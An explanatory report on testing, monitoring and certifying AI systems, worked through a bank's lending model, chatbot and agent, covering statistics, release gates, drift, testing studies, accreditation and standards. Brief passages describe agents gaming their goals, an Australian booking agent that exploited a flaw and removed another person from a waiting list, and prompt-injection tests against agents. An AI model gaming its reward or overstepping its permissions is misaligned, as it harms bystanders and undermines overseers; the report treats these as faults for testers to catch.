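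The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each of the 60 tests is then allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.05/60, or about 0.08%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, even if the tests overlap. However, the tests also miss more faults. A typical test that caught a certain fault 80% of the time before the correction would catch it only about 26% of the time after, and would need about 2.6 times as many cases to get back to 80%.

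The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported failures, instead of the chance of any false alarm. The tester calculates a p-value for each test, which is the probability that a good model would do at least this badly by luck, and sorts them from smallest to largest. The tester then finds the last p-value that is no greater than its position × 0.05/60, and reports that test and all those before it as failures. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004, and the rest are above 0.05. The tester would report all five using Benjamini–Hochberg, but only the first using Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a broad search for problems, such as checking 60 combinations of sex, ethnicity and age, where somebody will investigate each result anyway.

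When deciding on release, the bank could instead repeat each failed test on twice as many new cases and count only failures that happen again. This lowers the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the suite from 95% to about 14%, while the test in the example still detects the fault about 78% of the time. It adds little testing because most tests don't need repeating. The bank has to set this rule in advance and use new cases, or it will be tempted to rerun inconvenient tests until they pass.

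A failure that chance can't explain still counts when results are combined. If a bank's chatbot gives one customer another customer's file, that is a leak regardless of how many other tests the bank ran.

### Whether to award a single label

The best argument for a single label is that buyers need to compare products. A small lender choosing among ten models can't study 600 results, and without a label it may rely on price or advertising. A label that buyers understand also gives developers a commercial reason to improve.

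However, a label hides value judgements. An equally weighted average treats a one-point gain in accuracy as making up for a one-point loss in privacy, and the customers who lose privacy had no say in that trade-off. A hospital and a bank might reasonably choose different weights, but both would see the same grade.

A label also encourages developers to train to the test. If raising accuracy from 0.95 to 0.99 is easier than raising security from 0.30 to 0.34, a developer who wants a better average will work on accuracy, even though the security problem is far more urgent. Developers can also train on published test cases, so a chatbot might refuse 98% of a public list of hostile messages but only 60% of new ones. Testers should keep some cases secret and report a large gap between public and secret scores as a warning.

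Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer who submits ten slightly different versions has about a 40% chance of getting at least one pass, assuming the results are independent. The report should state how many versions the developer submitted.

Whether anyone should trust a label also depends on who awards it and what they certify. A label can be short without averaging the results. It could start with the weakest result, then list the version tested, the intended use, and whether the system met every minimum. Model A's label would start with "Security: 0.30, below the minimum of 0.70", which a buyer can understand as quickly as an average of 0.73.

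## Fitting tests into the life cycle of a model

A test result applies only to the version tested, which may last a few weeks. The bank will retrain its lending model, edit the chatbot's instructions and receive new versions of the models it rents. It also has to make decisions, such as which data to collect, before there is any model to test, so it needs to spread its tests throughout the system's life.

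### From planning to retirement

| Stage | Test | What it runs on | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Measure the errors of the present process and of a simple points table | Past applications | Whether to build a model, and what thresholds to set |
| Data | Look for missing values, impossible incomes, tiny groups and withdrawn permissions | Training and test files | Whether to train on the data or collect more |
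| Training | Compare errors on training data and new data | Candidate models | Which candidate to keep |
| Validation | Run the full suite | The whole system, on cases its developers haven't seen | Whether to release it |
| Deployment | Run the new version beside the old one, then on a few customers | Live applications | Whether to extend the release or go back |
| Monitoring | Track inputs, approvals, outcomes and attacks | The live system | Whether to leave it alone, restrict it, retrain it or switch it off |
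| Retirement | Try to reach the old model and use its passwords | Old addresses, accounts and files | Whether the shutdown is complete |

Early tests can save a lot of work. If some incomes in a bank's training data are monthly and others yearly, checking the file can reveal the problem in minutes. If nobody notices until validation, the bank has to correct the data, retrain the model and run the full suite again.

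Other faults appear only in live use. Suppose the training data took "years in current job" from employers' records, while the live system uses what the applicant types. The model could pass validation and then receive quite different numbers from real customers. To find this mismatch, the bank can save a sample of live inputs, recalculate them with the training program and check that the two sets match.

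A gradual release, often called a canary release, limits the harm from faults that earlier tests missed. If the bank gets 1,000 applications a day and sends 5% of them to the new version, a fault that affects 1% of applications has a 39% chance of appearing on the first day and a 97% chance of appearing within a week. The bank should wait at least a week before extending the release, though it still won't know by then which borrowers will repay.

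When the bank retires a model, it should check that no other program still sends requests to the old model and that the agent's passwords no longer work. It has to delete customers' data when the law requires, but it may need to keep a locked copy of the model to answer complaints about past decisions.

### Google's ML Test Score

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), an early attempt from Google to cover most of this cycle, lists 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the results, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four area totals. A team with totals of 6, 5, 5 and 1 therefore scores 1, which the paper treats as a sign of possible "serious holes in reliability", even though the team's average is 4.25.

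The score measures how thoroughly a team tests, so a team with a mediocre model could still score 7 if it ran all the tests automatically.

Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google, and none of the 28 tests was used by more than 80% of them. One of the least used was the check that a model gets the same inputs in training and in live use, even though mismatches had caused problems for many teams. One team found a thousand-line file of untested code that created its model's inputs. Another thought its speech system couldn't be biased because it handled only "vectors of numbers", until the interviewers asked how well it worked for speakers of African American English.

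The list suits models that learn from labelled data and are retrained often. It predates today's chatbots and agents, but gradual releases, practised rollbacks and checks of live inputs are just as useful for these newer systems.

### The UK's public-sector framework

The UK government's Cross-Government Testing Community published a beta version of its testing framework in June 2025, after a workshop that March, according to CDDO. The framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, covers four types of system:

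- **Rule-based systems** follow written rules, so testers check every rule and its boundaries. If a benefit is for people with incomes below £20,000, they should try an income of exactly £20,000.
- **Machine-learning systems** make predictions from data. Testers concentrate on data quality, accuracy on new cases and bias.
- **Generative systems** produce text, images or sound. Testers look for false, harmful or unsuitable outputs.
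- **Agents** act with some independence. Testers check that people can stop them and that they don't game their goals, like a cleaning robot that earns its reward without cleaning.

The tests come in nine modules, and teams choose among them according to the type of system and the risk. The bank could use them like this:

| Module | Example |
|---|---|
| Data and input validation | Catch a yearly income typed into the monthly box |
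| Functionality | Check predictions against past loans |
| Bias and fairness | Compare error rates by group |
| Explainability and transparency | Make the change a rejection letter suggests, and rerun |
| Robustness and adversarial testing | Blur payslips and attack the agent |
| Performance and efficiency | Measure response times when many customers call at once |
| System and integration | Follow an application from the web form to the decision |
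| User acceptance and ethical review | Watch loan officers use the system, and get reviewers' approval |
| Continuous monitoring and improvement | Compare this month's applicants with last year's |

The framework also matches 21 quality attributes to seven stages: planning, data, training, validation, operational readiness, deployment and monitoring. (Retirement is part of monitoring.) At the operational readiness stage, teams check that staff can overrule the system, reverse its decisions and shut it down. The number of stages varies by attribute:

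| Number of stages | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Five | Transparency |
| Four | Security, compliance |
| Three | Autonomy, fairness, safety, ethical compliance, side effects and reward hacking, accountability, performance efficiency, data correctness |
| Two | Explainability, reliability, maintainability, evolution, usability, accessibility, adaptability |
| One | Functional suitability, compatibility, portability |

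Functional suitability, the attribute closest to accuracy, appears at only one stage, although the framework's examples measure accuracy in both training and validation. Privacy falls partly under compliance with data-protection law and partly under security, rather than being a separate attribute. A team that relied on the table alone could easily test accuracy too late and not test privacy enough.

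The framework leaves the hardest decisions to each department, which has to choose its metrics, write its test cases and decide how much testing is enough. It is meant to help establish a minimum baseline, but it sets no pass marks. It requires no particular tools, though it recommends that language-model testers consider Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software.

There is little public evidence that anyone uses the testing framework. *Testing AI*, from NHSBSA, which runs payment and other services for the NHS, says NHSBSA's testers are "considering" a framework based on this one. A reader of CDDO's announcement promised to share it with colleagues. The approved guidance collected in the Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance, best practice and standards* does not appear to include the framework. CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale*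 (2026), a model for running AI services, draws on five other government frameworks. Departments may be using the testing framework without publishing anything about it, but nobody has shown that it improves their systems.

### Where thresholds come from

CDDO's 2026 model does set thresholds, which depend on how much harm a service could do. These are the defaults:

| Measure | Low risk | Medium | High | Critical |
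|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | At least 70% | 85% | 92% | 95% |
| Largest accuracy gap between groups, in points | At most 15 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Unsupported claims | At most 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Correct refusals of unsafe or unsuitable requests | At least 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

Departments can choose stricter values but need a board's approval for looser ones. This should stop a team from lowering a threshold after a bad result. However, CDDO doesn't explain where the numbers come from, and one accuracy threshold can't suit every task. The useless model described earlier, which predicts that everyone will repay, would meet even the 95% threshold for critical services.

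It is better to start from the cost of each kind of error. Suppose a missed default costs the bank £5,000 and a wrongly refused customer costs it £500 in lost profit. These are the results on 10,000 applications:

| | Present process | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed defaults | 250 | 200 |
| Good payers refused | 350 | 500 |
| Total errors | 600 | 700 |
| Cost to the bank | £1,425,000 | £1,250,000 |

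The new model makes more errors but saves the bank £175,000. A threshold based on the present error rate would have rejected it.

The calculation leaves out the effects on applicants. The new model wrongly refuses another 150 people, some of whom may lose a flat as a result, but it also stops 50 people from taking loans they can't repay. The bank should decide how to count these effects before it sees the results. Some failures, such as showing one customer another's file, should block a release however much the new model would save.

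### Release gates when outputs vary

A release gate is a rule that stops a model from being deployed until it passes specified tests. Breck and colleagues recommend combining a fixed threshold with a limit on how much worse a new version can be than the last one. The bank needs both. If the only rule were that each new version could lose up to 2 points of accuracy, five updates could reduce a chatbot from 92% to 82%. A fixed threshold of 90% would prevent that, but alone it wouldn't stop a sudden fall from 96% to 91%.

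Because a chatbot's answers vary, both rules have to allow for chance. For the fixed threshold, the whole confidence interval should be above the minimum. For the comparison, failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, since a small test may miss a real decline.

Suppose the old and new chatbots answer the same 1,000 questions and differ on 60 of them. The old one is right on 32 of these and the new one on 28. The new chatbot is 0.4 percentage points worse, with an interval from 1.9 points worse to 1.1 points better. It passes if the bank allows a loss of 2 points, but the result is inconclusive if the bank allows only 1. To show that the loss was less than 1 point, the bank would need about 6,400 questions, assuming the same pattern of answers.

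Agents cost more to run, so it helps to stop testing as soon as the result is clear. Checking an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stopping when it looks good would produce too many false passes. The sequential probability ratio test, a method from the 1940s, avoids this problem, and *AgentAssay* (2026) applies it to agents.

Suppose the bank wants to accept an agent that succeeds 95% of the time and reject one that succeeds 85% of the time, with a 5% chance of each mistake. After every run, the tester updates a total:

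- a failure adds ln(0.15/0.05), or about 1.10
- a success adds ln(0.85/0.95), or about −0.11.

The tester rejects the agent if the total reaches 2.94 and accepts it if the total falls to −2.94. An agent that never fails passes after 27 runs, and each failure adds about ten to the number of successes needed. Three failures in the first six runs are enough to reject an agent. On average, an agent at either of these success rates needs roughly 40 to 60 runs, compared with about 90 for a test of fixed length. The saving is smaller if the agent's true success rate is between the two.

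### What one run of the suite costs

Sixty tests with 1,000 cases each, repeated five times, require 300,000 model calls. If each call costs a penny and takes a second, the run costs £3,000 and takes 83 hours with calls made one at a time, or 100 minutes with 50 running at once.

For the bank's system, this count is too high for the models that don't need repeated runs and too low for the agent, which may call a language model many times per run. The suite has 12 tests for each type of model. The lending model gives the same answer every time, and the payslip reader and the telephone line normally do too, so their 36 tests need no repeats and take 36,000 calls. The chatbot's 12 tests, repeated five times, take 60,000 calls. The agent's tests also take 60,000 runs, but if each run calls a language model 20 times, that makes 1.2 million calls. The total is then about 1.3 million calls, more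 than 90% of them for the agent.

The bank can cut this by using fewer repeats, since new questions usually provide more information than repeated ones. It should also budget staff time for grading. Grading 200 answers for each of the chatbot's 12 tests, at two minutes per answer, would take 80 hours.

The full suite is too expensive to run every time someone edits a prompt. At 20 edits a week, even the simple count comes to six million calls, or £60,000. The bank can run cheaper checks more often:

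1. **On every change**, run ordinary software tests with simulated model replies, then about 100 real cases.
2. **Every night**, run a larger sample and the fixed attacks.
3. **Before a release**, run the full suite, and pay for adaptive attacks if the change is major.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes how to run the software tests. The tester replaces the model with a program that returns prepared replies, records each step the agent's software takes, and checks the steps automatically. For example, a prepared reply might instruct the software to send a customer's money abroad, and the test would check that the software blocks the transfer. These tests are fast and repeatable, but they can't detect a change in the real model. The paper reports case studies but doesn't measure how much time the method saves or how many faults it prevents.

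The 100 real cases are useful for catching common faults. They have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 3% of requests, but only a 39% chance for a fault that affects 0.5%.

When several agents work together, *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends testing each agent's prompt separately after every prompt or model change. A worse prompt in one agent can reduce the quality of the others' work without producing an error message. The paper bases the final decision to release on the share of goals the whole system achieves.

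### Which changes require a retest

CDDO's model has five triggers for retesting, and the response depends on the risk. These are shortened versions of the responses for low-risk and high-risk services:

| Change | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt or settings | A colleague reviews and logs it | A change board approves it, followed by a gradual release |
| Retraining | Compare with the earlier results | Repeat the full evaluation, with expert review |
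| New version of the department's own model | Record the changes | Release to 5%, then 25%, then everyone |
| Supplier changes its model | Tell the service's owner | Pause the service and test again |
| New documents for a chatbot to search | Spot-check the answers | Expert panel and tests of factual accuracy |

The list is a good start, but it doesn't clearly cover an agent that gets a new tool, or a service that attracts a new kind of customer. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. *Evaluate*, part of the Australian government's guidance on AI, warns that changing an AI system's parameters can matter much more than a small change to ordinary software would. It also says that a system that keeps learning in use needs closer monitoring because it can change without a formal update.

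A sensible rule is to rerun every test whose result the change could affect. If the bank lowers its lending cut-off from 90% to 88%, the model stays the same, but approval rates and the advice in rejection letters change, so the bank has to retest fairness and explanations but can skip the speech tests. If it retrains the lending model, it should rerun some cases that pass through the whole system and all of that model's tests, because fixing one property can damage another. When nobody can say which results a change might affect, the bank should run the full suite.

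### When a supplier changes its model

A supplier can replace the model behind the bank's chatbot without changing the bank's own software. The best protection is a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (2026), a proposal for assuring public-sector AI, suggests that government contracts require suppliers to keep version records detailed enough to reveal unannounced updates.

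The bank should also run its own check by asking the chatbot the same 200 questions every day. Suppose the daily score averages 92%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. An alert set two standard deviations below average (89%) would produce about eight false alarms a year. An alert set three below (87.5%) would produce about one false alarm every two years but would take longer to detect a small decline.

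A new model could be as accurate as the old one but much easier to hijack, so the daily questions should include some attacks, requests it should refuse, and requests for other customers' files. The tester should check these results separately.

Under CDDO's model, a department should presume that it must pause a service after any change by a supplier until testing is complete. This conflicts with the table of responses, which for low-risk services requires only telling the owner. A pause is reasonable for an agent that can change customers' records, but for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, it would probably do more harm than the risk justifies. In either case, the bank needs a fallback, such as an older model or staff who can take over, and should test it in advance.

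### Keeping test data unseen

Even a secret test set becomes less reliable when a team keeps using its scores to choose between versions. Suppose the bank tries 20 chatbots, each with a true accuracy of 92%. On 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the chatbots' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 93.6% on average, by luck. The bank would think it had improved its chatbot, but the winner would average about 92% on new questions.

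The effect can be smaller in practice, because similar models tend to make the same errors. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a long-used image benchmark. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. The researchers thought the new images were slightly harder, and found little sign that reusing the old ones had caused the fall. This is reassuring about rankings, but a bank with a fixed 90% threshold also needs the score to be right.

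The simplest defence against tuning a system to its tests is to keep three sets of cases. Developers can use the first as often as they like. The independent tester uses the second at each release and tells the developers only whether the system passed and the general kinds of failure it had. The third stays sealed, except that the tester uses part of it once or twice a year. If the system scores 94% on the second set and 88% on equally difficult cases from the third, the second set is no longer reliable.

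The bank also needs new test cases regularly. It can take them from customers' recent questions, after removing personal details, and move old release cases into the developers' set. When it tests a rented model, the questions go to the supplier, so the contract should forbid the supplier from training on them.

### Drift monitoring and alerts

Drift is a change over time in live inputs, or in their relation to the right outputs. Changes in inputs are easier to detect because the bank sees them immediately. Lenders often use the population stability index, which divides applicants into groups and adds up

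(new share − old share) × ln(new share/old share).

A common rule of thumb treats an index value below 0.1 as stable and a value above 0.25 as a large change. If the share of applicants under 25 rises from 10% to 40%, the index is 0.54, a clear alert. If it rises to 14%, the index is only 0.015, which the rule treats as stable. But the lending model described earlier is wrong so often for young applicants that this small rise pushes its overall error rate past the bank's 8% limit. The bank should instead estimate the error rate from the new mix of applicants and base the alert on that.

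A recession could change who repays while applications look the same. The bank could detect this only from loan outcomes, which may take years to become final. Breck and colleagues suggest comparing average predictions with actual results, using early outcomes where they exist, and paying people to label a sample of live cases. The bank could track missed payments in the first three months of each loan, an early but imperfect sign of default, and have staff grade 200 chatbot conversations a week.

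An alert is useful only if somebody responds to it. Several teams that Breck and colleagues interviewed had assumed that a larger team supplying their data or running the service around their model would notice any problems. Under CDDO's model, the service's owner is accountable for monitoring, and on-call engineers do the daily work. A named person must also be able to pause the AI or return to an earlier version. A drift alert that lasts for more than one monitoring cycle without anyone acting on it is a reason to pause the service.

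The bank should write down what each person can do without asking permission. For example, an on-call engineer should be able to stop the agent from changing customers' records, but not change the lending cut-off. Staff should practise the shutdown and time it. The bank also has to limit false alarms. If it tracks 60 measures daily and sets every alert at two standard deviations in the harmful direction, it will get about 500 false alarms a year, and staff will soon ignore them.

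Human checks can become less reliable too. The UK testing framework warns that staff may lose the skills they need to check an AI system or take over from it. If loan officers overrule a model less often, the model may have improved, or the officers may have stopped checking its decisions. The bank can find out by adding a few invented applications with obvious mistakes and counting how many the officers catch.

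### What developers actually test

Studies of agent software have found that developers mostly test the ordinary code around the model. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 frameworks and 439 applications. In the first version of the study, more than 70% of the testing effort went into tools and workflows, and less than 5% into the part where the model plans what to do. Only about 1% of tests involved prompts, although changing a prompt can change everything an agent does.

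Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, found a similar pattern in 157 popular open-source agent projects:

| Kind of test | Projects |
|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 (87.3%) |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or similar exercises | 78 (49.7%) |
| Prompt-injection, jailbreak or other adversarial tests | 8 (5.1%) |

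The researchers also identified 45 projects in which untrusted text, such as a web page, could influence an agent's later actions. Only eight projects in the study had adversarial tests, so at least 37 of these 45 had none. The researchers looked only at public files and didn't check whether the tests worked. Companies may run private tests, so the figures don't show how a bank or a large AI company tests its agents.

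Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, looked more closely at ten widely used agent systems. They measured how much of the code that handles the model's output runs during tests. They also planted small faults in that code and measured the share that the tests caught, called the mutation score. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines and caught 34% of the faults. Kimi Code's tests did best, running 93% of the lines and catching 71% of the faults, which shows that a test can run a line and still miss a fault in it.

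Ordinary software tests can reach this code, so its neglect is hard to excuse. The researchers built a tool that writes tests for it and found 122 faults in the systems, 88 of them previously unknown. Developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted.

### Proposals for continuous assurance

Several 2026 proposals would replace occasional reviews with continuous ones. *Beyond the Questionnaire* divides assurance into four parts: review before deployment, setting a baseline at launch, monitoring, and sharing lessons between organisations. At launch, a team would record the normal mix of inputs, set alert levels and formally hand the system over to the people who will run it. Recording the inputs is sensible because a bank, for example, can't tell whether its applicants have changed if it has no record of what they were like before.

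The proposal compares four well-known frameworks. It finds some provision for setting a baseline in the EU's AI Act but little in the other three, and no adequate way of sharing lessons between organisations in any of them. One person did the coding, and about six discussions with government practitioners shaped the design. No organisation has yet tested whether the proposal leads to fewer failures.

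*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) proposes that software continuously collect evidence and turn it into pass or fail results. Each result counts for or against a particular claim, and the results combine into a verdict on a system or a whole organisation. For example, if the bank claimed that its agent couldn't open other customers' files, a failed nightly test would immediately count against that claim.

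They compared 13 existing frameworks and found none ready for this kind of continuous assurance. Their own framework reached the top level, but on a benchmark they had designed. They also worked through one example, applying Australian government guidelines to Microsoft 365 Copilot. The example shows how the method would work, but not that it catches problems sooner than periodic testing. To test that, researchers could plant the same faults in several live systems, monitor half of them continuously and review the rest every three months. They could then compare how long each fault lasted and how many false alarms staff had to investigate.

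## Who runs the tests and what a pass certifies

A tester is independent only if somebody other than the bank chooses the tests, supplies the data and decides whether anyone sees a bad result. Using a standalone suite doesn't ensure this, and a firm the bank hires may control few of these decisions.

### Developers, hired firms and public bodies

| Tester | Access | Skill | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
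| Developer | Weights, code, training data and staff | Knows the system best, but may share its designers' blind spots | Wants to release the product |
| Hired firm | Whatever the contract allows | Has seen many companies' systems, but quality varies | Wants the client to hire it again |
| Public body | Whatever the law requires or the developer volunteers | Can draw on specialists and secret information | Answers to a government whose priorities may change |

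The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for large AI companies, argues that outside assessments can complement but not replace a developer's own testing. Its members have an interest in controlling their tests, but the argument is sound. Only the bank's staff might know, for example, that one branch used to record incomes after tax. The forum thinks outsiders are especially useful for highly specialised or classified subjects, where a developer may lack the data or expertise.

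The best evidence on how to pay testers comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most, but a regulator could easily copy the arrangement by charging every lender a fee and choosing the testers.

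The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund AI evaluation. It says that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is slightly overstated, because government institutes such as CAISI test some leading models. But a bank that buys an ordinary lending model is unlikely to find a government test of it.

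Voluntary promises don't solve this problem either. In an accord that the White House released on 29 September 2026, large AI companies agreed to have outside auditors or evaluators assess their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help to design a developer's safety controls, agree to examine only some of them and then issue a favourable report. The gap is real, though Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter rules.

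### What an outsider can test

An outsider with only black-box access can test part of every property:

| Property | What black-box access allows | What needs more access |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Score the outputs on the tester's own labelled cases | Check whether those cases were in the training data |
| Robustness | Blur, reword or delete inputs | Prove that no small change alters the output (weights) |
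| Security | Try evasion, model theft and prompt injection | Look for poisoned records or search for backdoors (data, weights) |
| Explainability | Make the change that a rejection letter suggests, and rerun | Randomise the weights, or read internal activity |
| Privacy | Ask a chatbot for other people's details | Measure membership inference properly (a list of training records) |
| Fairness | Swap names and compare decisions | Compare error rates among real applicants (outcomes and group membership) |

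For the lending model, an outside tester's biggest obstacle is lack of access to data, rather than to the model's weights. A tester can photograph 1,000 invented payslips and know the right figures for all of them, but can't find out whether invented borrowers would repay. Without records of the bank's past loans, an outsider can't measure the model's accuracy or compare its error rates between groups, however many applications the bank lets them submit.

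Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. In 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, cited their paper in support of giving evaluators information about training and deployment. Developers reasonably worry about losing trade secrets or customers' data. One solution is for the developer to run the tester's programs on its own computers while the tester watches, and to release only the results. The tester can then check the weights or the training records without taking a copy.

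Testing without the developer's agreement carries legal risks. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties* warns that researchers could face claims of violating copyright, a contract or a website's terms of service. A journalist who sent thousands of invented applications through the bank's web form might well break its terms. Some respondents to NTIA proposed a "safe harbor", a legal protection for such research.

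### Accrediting the testers

Accreditation is formal recognition that a testing organisation is competent to do specific tests. In other industries, it usually applies to particular methods, so a laboratory might be accredited to measure lead in drinking water but not bacteria.

In Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* accredits firms that test AI, not AI systems. The foundation's web page still lists the programme as expected to open in the third quarter of 2026, but AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that IMDA named the first five firms on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. According to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026), the assessment covers a firm's testing competence, track record, ability to deliver and financial sustainability. Firms pay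 no fee.

A testing firm's accreditation lasts 12 months and covers a stated scope of tests and risks. It doesn't guarantee that the systems the firm tests are safe. The AI Verify Foundation also warns buyers that an assessment applies only to the system as it was at the time, and doesn't cover later changes. A bank that edits its chatbot's instructions 20 times a week would make about 1,000 edits in the 12 months before the firm has to renew its accreditation.

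The assessments also exclude newly emerging risks, differences in how a company deploys the system, and risks from connecting it to other companies' systems. If the bank's agent behaves well alone but mishandles replies from the credit bureau, the assessment could miss that failure.

The programme is for firms that test generative AI applications, so accreditation is little evidence that a firm can test a tabular lending model. The published criteria also don't mention conflicts of interest. If the bank hires an accredited firm, the contract should forbid the firm from testing safeguards it helped build.

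On the same day, IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents, which its earlier kit for language-model applications did not cover. Testers identify the risks, design tests, study the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. They check whether the agent finished the task, which tools it used, what information it opened and whether it respected its permissions. Chee illustrates why the steps matter with a case from Australia, where an agent that was supposed to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. A test that checked only for a booking could have missed this.

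The UK has put more effort into building a market for assurance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party firms are a relatively small part of it. The roadmap says the market could grow to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to using AI. A larger market won't necessarily produce better tests, however. The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026, so its successor may change the plans.

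Two other British organisations are working on different parts of the problem. CREST, a non-profit that accredits cybersecurity firms, has a 2026 standard for testing AI. Its experience is in checking the professionals who attack systems to test them, so its work should be most useful for security. The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards, has a new centre for AI and is better placed to find out whether different testers get the same answer.

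An accrediting body needs to run experiments rather than review documents to find out whether a testing firm is competent. It could give the same speech model to five firms and ask each to measure the model's word error rate. If four reported about 5% and the fifth reported 11%, the fifth would have to explain the difference. The body could also plant 20 faults in a copy of a lending system and count how many each firm found. Finding 18 would be much stronger evidence of a firm's competence than a good description of its methods.

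### How far standards supply tests

An official standard sounds like a ready-made test with a pass mark, but most AI standards aren't. The international bodies ISO and IEC have published several that bear on a test suite:

- ISO/IEC 25059 sets out the qualities that an AI system should have, such as robustness and transparency.
- ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers how to measure and compare the performance of classification models.
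- ISO/IEC 42119 is a series on testing AI, which is appearing in parts.
- ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI.

The first three can help a tester choose tests, calculate metrics and report them consistently, but the bank still has to decide what result is good enough for lending. Companies most often advertise the fourth, because an outside body can certify that they meet it. The certificate covers the organisation's management, so a bank could earn one by keeping good records, assigning responsibilities and reviewing its risks, and still have a lending model that is wrong about 30% of young applicants.

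European standards will carry more legal weight. If a high-risk system meets a harmonised standard, regulators presume that it meets the matching requirement of the AI Act. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first checks that each published standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*.

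These standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first, published in October 2026, covers quality management, so it is again about how an organisation works. The rest are still in development.

The European committee on AI standards has published 18 documents and has 35 in development, according to a fact sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality website. The published documents include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, but the standards closest to a test suite, on risk management and trustworthiness, are still drafts.

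The delay is one reason why the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI set new dates:

| High-risk systems | Date on which the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that could deny someone a loan as an example of a high-risk use, so a bank that lends in the EU will need its lending model to meet the rules from December 2027. But nobody outside the bank has to test the model first. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, which reproduces the law, the developer of such a system follows a procedure based on internal control, without a notified body (an outside organisation that a government has authorised to assess products). Regulators can investigate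 later, but a customer who sees that the model complies with the AI Act shouldn't assume that an independent tester has approved it.

### The case for certifying systems

*Closing the AI Trust Gap*, published by the Digital Trust Council in July 2026, argues that the market needs independent certificates because buyers can't tell careful developers from careless ones. It borrows the economist George Akerlof's explanation of why bad used cars can drive good ones out of the market.

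Suppose a well-tested lending system costs £250,000 to build and is worth £300,000 to a bank, while a poorly tested one costs £80,000 and is worth £100,000. If banks can't tell them apart and think half are well tested, they will pay at most £200,000 for either. The careful developer loses £50,000 on each sale and stops selling. Only poorly tested systems remain, and banks will pay no more than £100,000 for them. A certificate that banks trusted would let the careful developer charge £300,000.

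Investors seem to have the same difficulty. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* cites a survey of 56 people in venture capital, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially. Only 27% felt their firm had the expertise to judge those practices.

The paper sets five requirements for a certification scheme:

1. It should produce standard results that buyers can compare.
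2. It should evaluate systems in real use, and keep doing so, instead of testing only a model before release.
3. It should measure benefits as well as risks.
4. The evaluators should be independent of the AI industry, under public-interest oversight.
5. The result should be simple enough for buyers, investors and regulators to use.

It then rates ten existing schemes and frameworks, from the EU's AI Act to companies' own toolkits. None gets the top rating for measuring impact. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme aimed at consumers, gets the top rating for giving the market a usable signal, and six get no credit for it. The ratings are based on documents, so they describe what each scheme is meant to do rather than how well it works.

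The third requirement is the most original and the hardest to meet. The bank could report that it approved 10% more good payers after introducing its model, but an improving economy might explain the increase. To measure the model's benefit, the bank could send a random half of its applications through the old process for several months. It would then have to wait for outcomes, and might have retrained the model before they arrived. The paper proposes basic certificates for evidence that many companies already have and higher levels for stronger evidence. This is sensible as long as buyers know that a basic certificate provides little evidence of benefits.

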